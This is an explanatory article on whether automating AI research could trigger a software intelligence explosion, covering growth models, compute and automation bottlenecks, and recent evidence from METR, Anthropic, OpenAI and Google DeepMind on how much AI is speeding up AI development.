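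If r is below 1, acceleration can't sustain itself, but several years of progress could still arrive in a few months, which would be an intelligence explosion of a kind. The example starts at today's pace, although replacing thousands of researchers with millions would presumably cause a jump. *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) includes such an initial speed-up in its model. Even with λ as low as ⅓, a thousandfold increase in staff makes research ten times as fast, if it isn't short of anything else. Every time in the last column would then shrink to a tenth, and nine doublings would take under seven months instead of more than three years.

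### Where the example breaks down

In the case with r = 1.39, the doublings get shorter by the same proportion each time, so their lengths add up to a finite total even if they go on forever:

4.5 + 3.4 + 2.6 + 2.0 + … = 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.763) ≈ 19 months

The pace reaches ten times today's at about 17 months, a hundred times at 18.8 months, and infinity at 19. It reaches infinity in a finite time for any r above 1, but takes longer the closer r is to 1.

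This should not be read as a forecast. Chan and colleagues point out that some problems have to be solved in sequence and that hardware has a limited speed. Economists have tested the model against growth of a few percent a year, but here it is applied to growth hundreds of times faster. Ho and Whitfill add that the model sets no limit on how many researchers can usefully work in parallel. With enough researchers, the equation would allow any amount of progress in five minutes, before anyone could finish an experiment.

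The equation becomes doubtful well before month 19. By the ninth doubling, it implies that software quality doubles in 16 days, while a large training run can currently take three months or more. This isn't a strict contradiction, because developers can improve a model without retraining it from scratch. But even the 17-month figure depends on the equation holding in conditions where it may well fail.

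One fix is to let r fall over time. In Davidson and Houlden's model, returns get worse as software approaches the physical limit on its efficiency, so progress eventually slows. An explosion could then continue for some time before leveling off. How far it went would depend on how much room for improvement there was at the start, which nobody knows.

### Accelerating forever without reaching infinity

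In a paper of August 2026, Ord examines what it takes for a growth curve to become vertical at a definite date, as the curve in the example does at 19 months. He writes the usual model as dA/dt = kA^r, where k is a constant. His r is the whole exponent, which is 1 + λ − β in the notation used here, not the returns to research effort.

With λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, Ord's exponent and the returns to research effort are both 1.39, but they are equal only because β is close to 1. If λ were 0.70 and β 0.505, the returns would still be 1.39, but Ord's exponent would be about 1.2. Both quantities are above 1 in the same cases, so either one can be used to tell whether growth accelerates, but substituting one for the other may still make the timing badly wrong.

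In this model, growth that is faster than exponential always reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this is a result of choosing a power of A, and that it fails for other equations. Suppose that dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any function that stays positive. Gaining a small amount dA takes a time of dA/f(A), because time is distance divided by speed. Adding up these times from the starting level A₀ gives the total time to reach infinity:

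t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If the total is finite, the curve becomes vertical at that time. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. If the total is infinite, A still grows without limit but stays finite at every date.

His main example is dA/dt = A log A. The percentage growth rate is now log A, which rises as A rises, so growth is faster than exponential. Starting from A = 2, the first doubling takes 0.69 units of time, and the next three take 0.41, 0.29 and 0.22. The doubling times keep shrinking, but so gradually that their total grows without limit. A grows doubly exponentially, which means the exponent itself grows exponentially.

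Research could follow this pattern if A were the number of AI researchers and each one became slightly more productive as the others shared their discoveries. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, perhaps the best-known promoter of a technological singularity, preferred this equation because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Ord thinks this case would matter little on its own, since even a small amount of fishing out or stepping on toes would upset the balance. It becomes important once he allows for the time each improvement takes.

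### Generation time

The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, so every small gain in software quality speeds up research immediately. In practice, people or AI systems must first develop the improvement, test it, perhaps train a new model, and deploy the result. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the generation time. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes a similar delay between a gain in capability and the resulting rise in research productivity.

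If there is a minimum time between generations, capability stays finite at every date, no matter how fast the gains grow, because only a finite number of generations fit in before then and each adds a finite amount. In a continuous model, dA/dt = A² reaches infinity at a definite date, but if the same gains come in steps of fixed length, growth is only doubly exponential.

For the curve to become vertical, generation times must shrink quickly enough that infinitely many of them fit into a finite period. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who argued that a runner can never finish a race because half of the remaining distance is always left to cover. Generation times of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on meet the condition because they add up to 1, but times of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on don't, because their sum grows without limit. The gains must also add up to more than any fixed amount,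 though each gain needn't be larger than the last.

Ord's examples show how little the size of the gains matters. If generation times shrink as 1/n, where n is the number of the generation, the curve never becomes vertical, even if each generation multiplies A by 2^A. If they shrink slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, it does become vertical, even if the nth generation adds only 1/n. Solomonoff's speed explosion, with its halving generation times, meets both conditions for a vertical curve.

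Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. A new method of making chips can take decades, and a better way of training a model takes months. A system might rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, but the gains from this are limited while the model itself stays the same. He considers it plausible that growth would first accelerate as AI took over the research and shortened generation times, then settle into a faster but steady exponential once they could get no shorter, and finally level off near some limit.

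This changes the 17-month example less than one might expect. Suppose that each doubling takes one trip round the loop and that no trip can take less than a month. The first six doublings are unchanged and take about 15 months. After that, quality doubles every month, which is four and a half times today's pace. Progress no longer accelerates and quality never becomes infinite, but software improves about 4,000-fold a year for as long as the monthly doublings last. Ord himself warns that a constant tenfold speed-up, with no acceleration at all, would bring a decade of progress every year.

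It is also hard to tell what sort of growth is under way while it is happening. AI capability would never become infinite if its monthly growth rate kept rising by the same amount, from 10% to 20% to 30% and so on. But someone applying the usual model to those first three months might conclude that it was heading for infinity. Whether a curve becomes vertical depends on its entire future course, so it can't be determined from a few months of measurements. Ord suggests that governments might require frontier labs to report their generation times.

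### How far can we trust the measured r?

Software progress and compute grew together over the period the estimates cover. If larger computers made some of the software improvements possible, r would be lower in a software intelligence explosion, where compute hardly grows. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which brings large savings when training compute is high but fairly small ones when it is low.

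Excluding efficiency gains that depend on scale could greatly lower the estimate of r. Tadepalli cites research by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older designs with and without particular innovations. The researchers accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but only a factor of about 2.6 was independent of scale. Dividing the rate of scale-independent progress by the growth in laboratory staff would give an r of about 0.1. The fall in the cost of running models, Tadepalli's preferred evidence, gives about 1.4 on its own. The low figure is probably too pessimistic, because developers already have a great deal of compute and could keep finding improvements that work well at that scale. Still, the range from 0.1 to 1.4 is too wide to support a confident forecast.

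The measures of labour are weak too. Counting papers on language models leaves out ideas from other subfields. Ho and Whitfill mention residual connections, which let information skip layers of a neural network and were adopted from computer vision. The direction of the resulting error isn't clear. Counting only the staff of AI companies leaves out university research, which has probably grown more slowly, so including it would lower the growth rate of effort and raise r.

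The estimates also leave open whether research would run short of compute for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025) examined this possibility in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data from four leading companies.

A deeper problem is that the model equates efficiency with intelligence. It describes what Ord calls a labour explosion, but some research may need better researchers rather than more of them. Tadepalli points out that in this model, some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. That is hard to believe. If ability matters more than numbers, gains in capability could be worth far more than the model allows, and the true r would be higher. But Ho and Whitfill note that intelligence may also have grown much more slowly than efficiency, which would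 lower r.

Some measures of capability could reach infinity without anything remarkable happening. Ord's example is the average time a system works before it makes a mistake. This time becomes infinite if the system's success rate on a certain set of tasks reaches 100%, even if it cannot do anything outside that set.

Tadepalli tries to address the problem by separating efficiency from capability, which in this model means the share of research tasks that AI can do. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress, and if only capability improves, the same compute has to cover more and more tasks. When Tadepalli drew random values for the uncertain inputs 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli warns against treating this as the probability of an explosion, because the ranges for the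 inputs come from noisy historical data. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in most draws, and knowing its rate of progress exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs together.

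## What could hold the feedback loop back?

The simplest growth models of AI research have labour as their only input. A real laboratory also needs computers to run experiments on, data to train on and time for training to finish, and some of its work may be hard to automate. An automated laboratory might have the equivalent of several million researchers, but a shortage of computers, data or time would leave most of them with nothing useful to do.

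### Compute for experiments

Researchers test ideas by training models with them, which can take a lot of compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and the final training of released models only 10%. In a software intelligence explosion, the number of researchers would multiply while the stock of computers stayed the same.

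How much limited compute would hold back the feedback loop depends on whether researchers and compute are substitutes or complements. Two inputs are substitutes if more of one can make up for a shortage of the other, as gas can for electricity in heating a house. They are complements if each is of little use without the other, like buses and bus drivers. Extra researchers might substitute for compute by designing experiments more carefully and dropping bad ideas before testing them. But if every promising idea eventually needs a large test, extra researchers would mostly add to the number of ideas waiting to be tested.

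Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements. A standard formula combines compute K and labour L into research effort F:

F = (½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The equal weights are only for illustration, and when σ is exactly 1 the formula becomes √(K × L). If K and L both start at 1 and only labour grows, research effort rises as follows:

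| σ | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with a million times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.98 times | just under 2 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 2 (substitutes) | 30 times | 250,000 times |

In Whitfill and Wu's analysis, if σ is above 1, an explosion requires the usual condition that r, the returns to research effort, exceed 1. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, and progress can accelerate only if ideas get easier to find as the field advances. They think that last condition is fairly implausible, because it would mean human researchers could set off an explosion without help from AI.

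In the intermediate case, acceleration is harder but still possible. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling labour alone then speeds up progress by 46%, and r would have to exceed 1 ÷ 0.55, or about 1.8, for progress to accelerate with compute fixed. Ho and Whitfill's central estimate of r for language models, 1.89, is only just above this threshold.

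To measure σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek divided their budgets from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies responded by using about 2.6% more of it per employee for every 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute. That gives an elasticity of 2.58, which would make researchers and compute strong substitutes.

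The same purchases imply a different elasticity if an experiment is informative only when its size keeps pace with the company's largest training runs. These runs grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation got cheaper. On this assumption, the companies bought more compute just to keep running the same number of useful experiments, and the estimated elasticity is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

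The answer depends on whether useful experiments must grow with frontier training runs, which can't be determined from the data. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They didn't know how much compute the companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. The estimate that 90% of OpenAI's compute went to experiments implies a ratio of nine to one, although the two figures may count different things. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their assumption could make their second result badly wrong. Their first result is also sensitive to how they calculated the price of compute. A different method lowered the elasticity to 0.89, which would make the inputs weak complements.

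Better use of small experiments would relieve the shortage. If a laboratory could predict large-scale results from experiments a thousandth of the size, it could run a thousand times as many. Chan and colleagues note that some extrapolation from very small scales already works. But in Whitfill and Wu's model, a one-time improvement raises the ceiling without removing it. To keep progress accelerating, the automated researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating.

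A company can also buy more computers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, so the assumption of fixed hardware fits best if the explosion takes only months. Over several years, power, money and public opposition would become more important limits. At least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after local objections.

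### Do better algorithms need bigger training runs?

The lowest estimate of r, about 0.1, counts only algorithms that save the same proportion of compute in small training runs as in large ones. It is based on results from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), which tested the main innovations of 2012 to 2023 on small language models. Most of the innovations cut the compute needed by less than half, and the saving did not seem to depend on scale.

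The transformer was the large exception. The LSTM, the older design it replaced, needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that the gap was about 77 times at the amounts of compute used in 2017, and it widens further with scale. The other scale-dependent change was a better rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more training text. In a revised version of the paper, these two changes account for 88% of the efficiency gains that the researchers can explain, measured on a logarithmic scale, so a laboratory that never bought bigger computers would have missed most of those gains.

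The 88% depends on a very long extrapolation, because the largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns), thousands of times fewer than today's leading models. Cunningham and colleagues accept that past algorithmic progress brought larger gains at larger scales, but they suggest that growing compute could be the reason. Researchers had little reason to look for algorithms suited to computers they were about to replace, or for ones that needed computers they would not have for decades. If compute stopped growing, they might find improvements that work at the scale they have.

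Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought gives a different reply in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026). He agrees that they do, but thinks the effect is small. He guesses that AI companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months. Compute grows much less in a few months than in a decade, so little of the progress they measure should actually come from scale. The argument is sensible, but it depends on that guess, and Davidson asks companies to publish the data that would settle it.

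More recent evidence from Anthropic suggests that capabilities can rise quickly without much larger training runs. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in model capabilities. He compared models' scores on a general capability index with their pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on the index. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. Reinforcement learning after the first stage can produce gains that pretraining loss doesn't measure.

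IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said progress could speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much.

Kaplan's statement and Gundlach's results can both be true. Gundlach and colleagues studied the first stage of training up to 2023, while many of the recent gains came from later stages. A training run of 10^26 calculations is also enormous by the standards of 2012, and large enough to benefit from scale-dependent algorithms. Kaplan's evidence makes it less likely that progress would stall because training runs stopped growing. It is much weaker evidence about whether limits on experiments would stall progress, since a company may need a great many experiments to find the methods that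 make one modest training run so productive.

### Tasks that are hard to automate

Suppose that 10% of the work in a 100-day research project can't be sped up. Those 10 days remain however fast machines do the rest, so the project can go at most ten times as fast. If machines do the other 90 days' work ten times as fast, the project takes 10 + 9 = 19 days, a speedup of only 5.3 times. For a hundredfold speedup, the share that can't be sped up would have to be 1% or less.

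This arithmetic assumes that the laboratory goes on working in the same way. Tadepalli models one that reorganises. Human researchers leave the tasks that AI can do and concentrate on the rest, and the laboratory does extra automated work to make up for what people can't get done. With unlimited AI labour, the most research it can do is:

maximum research = L × h^(−1/(1−σ))

L is the number of human researchers, h is the share of tasks that only humans can do, and σ now measures how well one research task can substitute for another. If h is 10% and tasks can't substitute for each other at all (σ = 0), the maximum is ten times what the humans could do alone, as before. With Tadepalli's central value of σ = 0.61, the maximum is about 370 times. The 0.61 comes from an earlier model of AI automation rather than from observations of AI research, so it is close to a guess, even though the maximum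 depends heavily on it.

The ceiling also rises as automation spreads. Tadepalli estimates how quickly using "time horizons" measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Based on the spread of lengths among METR's 96 tasks, each doubling would automate about 60% of the work that still needs people, cutting a human share of 10% to 4% and then to 1.6%.

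The estimate treats longer tasks as harder. This seems reasonable for programming, but less so for research judgement. Deciding which of two projects to abandon may take an experienced researcher five minutes and still be among the last things AI learns to do well.

Uneven automation could also produce a burst of progress that soon stalls. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, two necessary processes each use compute, and AI can improve only one of them. If each uses half of the compute, reducing that one's use to zero halves the total, and it can then yield no further savings. Some improvements also have low limits. If the code that runs calculations on a chip is already 50% efficient, research can at most double its efficiency.

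Several feedback loops together might overcome a bottleneck that would stop any one of them. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek model innovation as a network in which progress in one sector, such as software, helps research in others, such as hardware. They use a matrix (a table of numbers) to show how strongly each sector's level of technology affects the speed of progress in every sector. In their model, growth accelerates if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, a measure of the combined strength of all the loops, is above 1.

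Suppose, for illustration, that a 1% improvement in either software or hardware speeds up its own progress by 0.7% and the other's by 0.4%. Either feedback loop would fade on its own, because 0.7 is below 1. But if both improve by 1%, progress in each speeds up by 0.7% + 0.4% = 1.1%, which is enough for growth to accelerate.

The main result, as Chan and colleagues summarise it, is that an explosion is possible in principle if automation of software and hardware research advances fast enough, even though some tasks hold it back. This counters the claim that any task that is hard to automate rules out an explosion. It doesn't show whether automation will advance that fast, and Chan and colleagues say we lack data on which tasks will stay hard to automate. An explosion that relied on hardware would also be delayed by the need for factories.

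### Data, slow feedback and long training runs

AI models have learned mostly from internet text and examples from experts. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028, the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress. People may also struggle to write useful examples for systems that outperform them.

Mathematics and programming tasks that can be checked automatically ease the shortage, because a model can learn from its own attempts. Much AI research suits this method, since an AI agent can change code and measure whether training gets faster. Biology suits it less well, because experiments on living cells can go no faster than the cells themselves. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. AI could become extremely good at mathematics, software and improving its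 own algorithms while remaining much less useful for messier work.

Training time is a simpler limit. A laboratory whose large training runs each take three months will be slow to produce each new generation of models, however clever its researchers are. More efficient training helps, but the laboratory must choose between faster runs and better models. If efficiency tripled, it could train an equally good model in one month or a better one in three. Chan and colleagues find no direct evidence on how much the delay could be reduced by more efficient training or by improving models without retraining them.

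During an 11-week investigation at Anthropic in 2026, METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). This is probably the most direct evidence available, but outsiders can't check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Even a year without bottlenecks wouldn't show that none would appear once AI did nearly all the research.

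### Adding it all up

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the whole loop by multiplying three numbers. If the product is above 1, progress can accelerate without more human staff or compute.

The first number is r, which they put at about 1. The third is how much software improvements raise capability, measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. Past data suggest that each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. They know least about the second number, how much each extra point adds to research effort, so they work out how large it would have to be. With r at 1, research effort must double for every doubling of efficiency, so a gain of 4.5 points must double research effort, or raise it by roughly 15% per point.

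They then compare this with actual progress. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so the loop has a little under 60% of the strength it needs. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the loop even weaker. But they also think each point raises productivity more now than it used to, so an average over the whole period may understate the loop's current strength.

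Naam uses the same model and finds a much weaker loop, with a fifth to a tenth of the required strength. If the other two numbers stay the same, each point of capability adds only about 1.5% to 3% to research effort. Over 16 points, AI would have made research roughly 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive, instead of four times. Naam argues that impressive AI statistics translate into much smaller gains in real research, and that progress has kept its pace only because companies keep spending exponentially more. The first argument is persuasive, since an engineer who writes four times as much code doesn't make four times as many discoveries. He also wrote in September 2026 that there were no signs of acceleration, but METR reported some at Anthropic in November.

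The result depends just as much on how fast software is improving, and estimates of that vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues use a threefold gain in efficiency each year. They also cite Gundlach's figures of 1.5-fold at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier, and another estimate of tenfold for all stages of training combined. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives about sixfold. The table shows how the loop changes if only this rate varies and AI still adds 9% to research effort for each point.

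| Yearly gain in software efficiency | r | Research effort needed per point | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.4 | 42% | 0.2 |
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% | 0.5 |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% | 0.6 |
| 6-fold | 1.6 | 9% | 0.9 |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% | 1.2 |

The loop ranges from as weak as Naam says, at the top of the table, to already self-sustaining at the bottom. The bottom rows probably overstate its strength, because the tenfold estimate includes recent training methods and companies' research effort has probably grown faster in the same period, which would bring r back down. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds an even faster rate of 16-fold to 60-fold a year, but it measures how much less compute developers need to match a capability that somebody has already reached, which is usually easier than reaching it first.

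Tadepalli's simulations instead test whether the loop would eventually sustain itself if recent trends continued, and 49% of them produced an explosion. Capability improved fast enough in 85% of the simulations, but efficiency did in only 56%. None of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

Cunningham and colleagues measure a period in which people did most of the research, whereas in Tadepalli's model the share of tasks that need people keeps shrinking towards zero. The loop could therefore be too weak today, at 0.6, and still pass the threshold of 1 later as AI takes over more of the work.

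The 49% figure leaves out experimental compute, as Tadepalli acknowledges. If extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments, as in Whitfill and Wu's second result, the figure should be close to zero. If labour and compute combine as in Tadepalli's later article, efficiency returns would need to exceed about 1.8, and a rough calculation from the published interval suggests that only about one simulation in nine would exceed that. The model also leaves out the possibility that AI will judge which research to pursue better than any human, and this could raise the figure.

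Companies could narrow this range considerably. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of extra labour and compute, then comparing their progress. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would bring nearly as much progress as doubling both, compute is probably not much of a bottleneck.

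## How much is AI speeding up AI research today?

People measure AI's effect on AI research in four ways: how much code AI writes, how many research tasks it completes without help, how productive it makes researchers, and how quickly AI itself is improving. These measures can differ enormously. In the third quarter of 2026, each of Anthropic's engineers contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024, while the best outside estimate is that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. An intelligence explosion is an acceleration in AI improvement, so the other measures matter only as far as they affect the pace of that improvement.

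### AI-written code

Anthropic's Claude models wrote only a few percent of the code added to the company's own software before it released its coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2025. By May 2026 they wrote more than 80%, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The share was over 90% in September, according to a company securities filing that Infobae reported on in October 2026. The filing also gives the 45-fold figure.

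The share of code written by AI can rise without saving anyone time. Suppose an engineer who used to write 100 lines a day still writes them, and has AI write another 900 for small tools that nobody would otherwise have built. AI now writes 90% of the code and total output is ten times as large, but the original work takes as long as before. Some of this happens at Anthropic, where staff use Claude for exploratory tools and for clean-up work they had long put off. The typical engineer there added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic said this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain. If the later figure counts code the same way, output per engineer then grew more than fivefold in a single quarter, and it is very hard to believe that research output grew that much too.

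More code also won't speed up research that is limited by something else, such as human review or computers for experiments. Google DeepMind seems to be an example. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reported that AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but the lab had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the lab's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the lab attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

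But in a late November interview reported by The News International, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Both statements could be true if the effect is recent, or too small to stand out in the index. The October statement probably deserves more weight because it describes a measurement rather than an impression.

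### Research tasks completed without help

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents succeed at tasks its researchers give them. In October 2026, the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) explains how the company produced an earlier set of such figures. An AI system judged whether each session had succeeded and estimated how long the task would have taken a person. The analysis left out sessions with unclear outcomes. People had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, so success without help is the stricter test.

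The success rate depends on both how good the agents are and which tasks researchers give them. If agents succeed at 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, an even mixture gives a success rate of 35%. If researchers learn to hand over nine easy tasks for every hard one, the rate rises to 55% without any improvement in the agents. Researchers could also hand over harder tasks as they come to trust the agents, in which case the success rate would understate the agents' improvement. OpenAI acknowledges that the mixture may have changed, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

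The agents' success also varies a lot by type of work. They succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs and 72% of technical questions, but only 29% of tasks building environments for training and testing models and 25% of tasks writing code for systems that run models for users. Very little of the agents' output is planning. OpenAI's researchers credited people with nearly all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although some who worked on the first stage of training said they had developed ideas together with the company's Codex agent, and one said Codex had supplied important ones.

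Anthropic uses a broader measure, the share of its AI research and development work led by Claude. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that this share was 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models of whether a model or a person was leading, and it is hard to know how far to trust those ratings.

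Tests with a fixed goal give clearer results. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. In another experiment, agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time and cost about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

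Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic picked 129 moments at which a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, then had models suggest alternatives. A separate Claude model rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. The increase suggests that Claude's judgement is improving. It doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than researchers, because Anthropic chose moments when the researchers had gone wrong.

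### Longer tasks

METR measures models' time horizons, the length of tasks they can complete with a 50% success rate, and these have been growing faster. Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks of about four minutes in March 2024. A model released a year later could handle an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours. The doubling time has fallen from about seven months to roughly four, and *METR Time Horizons* puts it at three months on data from 2025 alone.

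These figures have become less reliable as the models have improved. Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR could no longer set a clear upper limit on its ability. The newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that the apparent acceleration might therefore be a statistical artefact. Even with the long tasks it had added in January 2026, METR could say only that Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours. Some models may also have seen the answers. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, about a third of the tasks METR took from one collection had solutions that could be in the models' training data.

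Half of the attempts at a task of this length fail, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean a researcher can leave an agent alone for 12 hours. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is always much shorter and, as Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* argues, more useful for deciding how much work to delegate without checking. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

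### Are researchers more productive?

Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams in March 2026, and the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI. By October, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated the gain at about 12 times, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express.

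There are good reasons to doubt such answers. In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced developers worked on their own open-source projects, with AI allowed on only some tasks. They took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them about 20% faster. METR later gave an AI agent some of the same tasks, and its code often passed all the automated tests but very rarely passed human review.

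The tools have improved a lot since then. In newer data that METR discussed in February 2026, developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. This probably understates the benefit, because many developers left out tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The old 19% figure is weak evidence about today's agents, but the trial still shows how badly people can misjudge their own speed.

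It is also unclear what "four times as productive" means. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests a strict interpretation: the company would do equally well if its employees lost their AI tools but did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. The post calls a gain that large very unlikely. METR considered the October polls very weak evidence, partly because staff put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

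OpenAI asked 101 members of its research organisation what they would give up for three months to keep their advanced coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team or 30% of the team's compute, according to iXBT. If 60% of a team with agents is worth as much as the whole team without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. The choice is hypothetical, but the question is more useful because it makes people compare AI with something whose value they know.

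Even a correct productivity figure overstates how much research speeds up if research also needs compute. In Tadepalli's model, the pace of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 when compute stays fixed. If productivity gains count as extra labour, multiplying productivity by 1.7 multiplies the pace by 1.3, while multiplying it by 4 or 12 multiplies the pace by 2.1 or 3.9. The survey answers are therefore compatible with anything from a modest speed-up to a very large one.

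### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on the pace of progress comes from METR's investigation at Anthropic between August and October 2026. METR's staff interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, including results for models that Anthropic had not released. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

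METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, or roughly two years of earlier progress per year. The result depends on which models the comparison includes and how METR analyses the scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives several of the alternatives, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives Anthropic's own earlier figure.

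| Estimate | Pace compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without the newest internal models | 1.7 times |
| METR's main estimate, with those models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's range across other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's estimate with models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure with all developers. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that progress was about twice as fast, but they would not be surprised if it was 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They limit this conclusion to well-specified tasks because the index is mostly tasks whose answers are easy to check.

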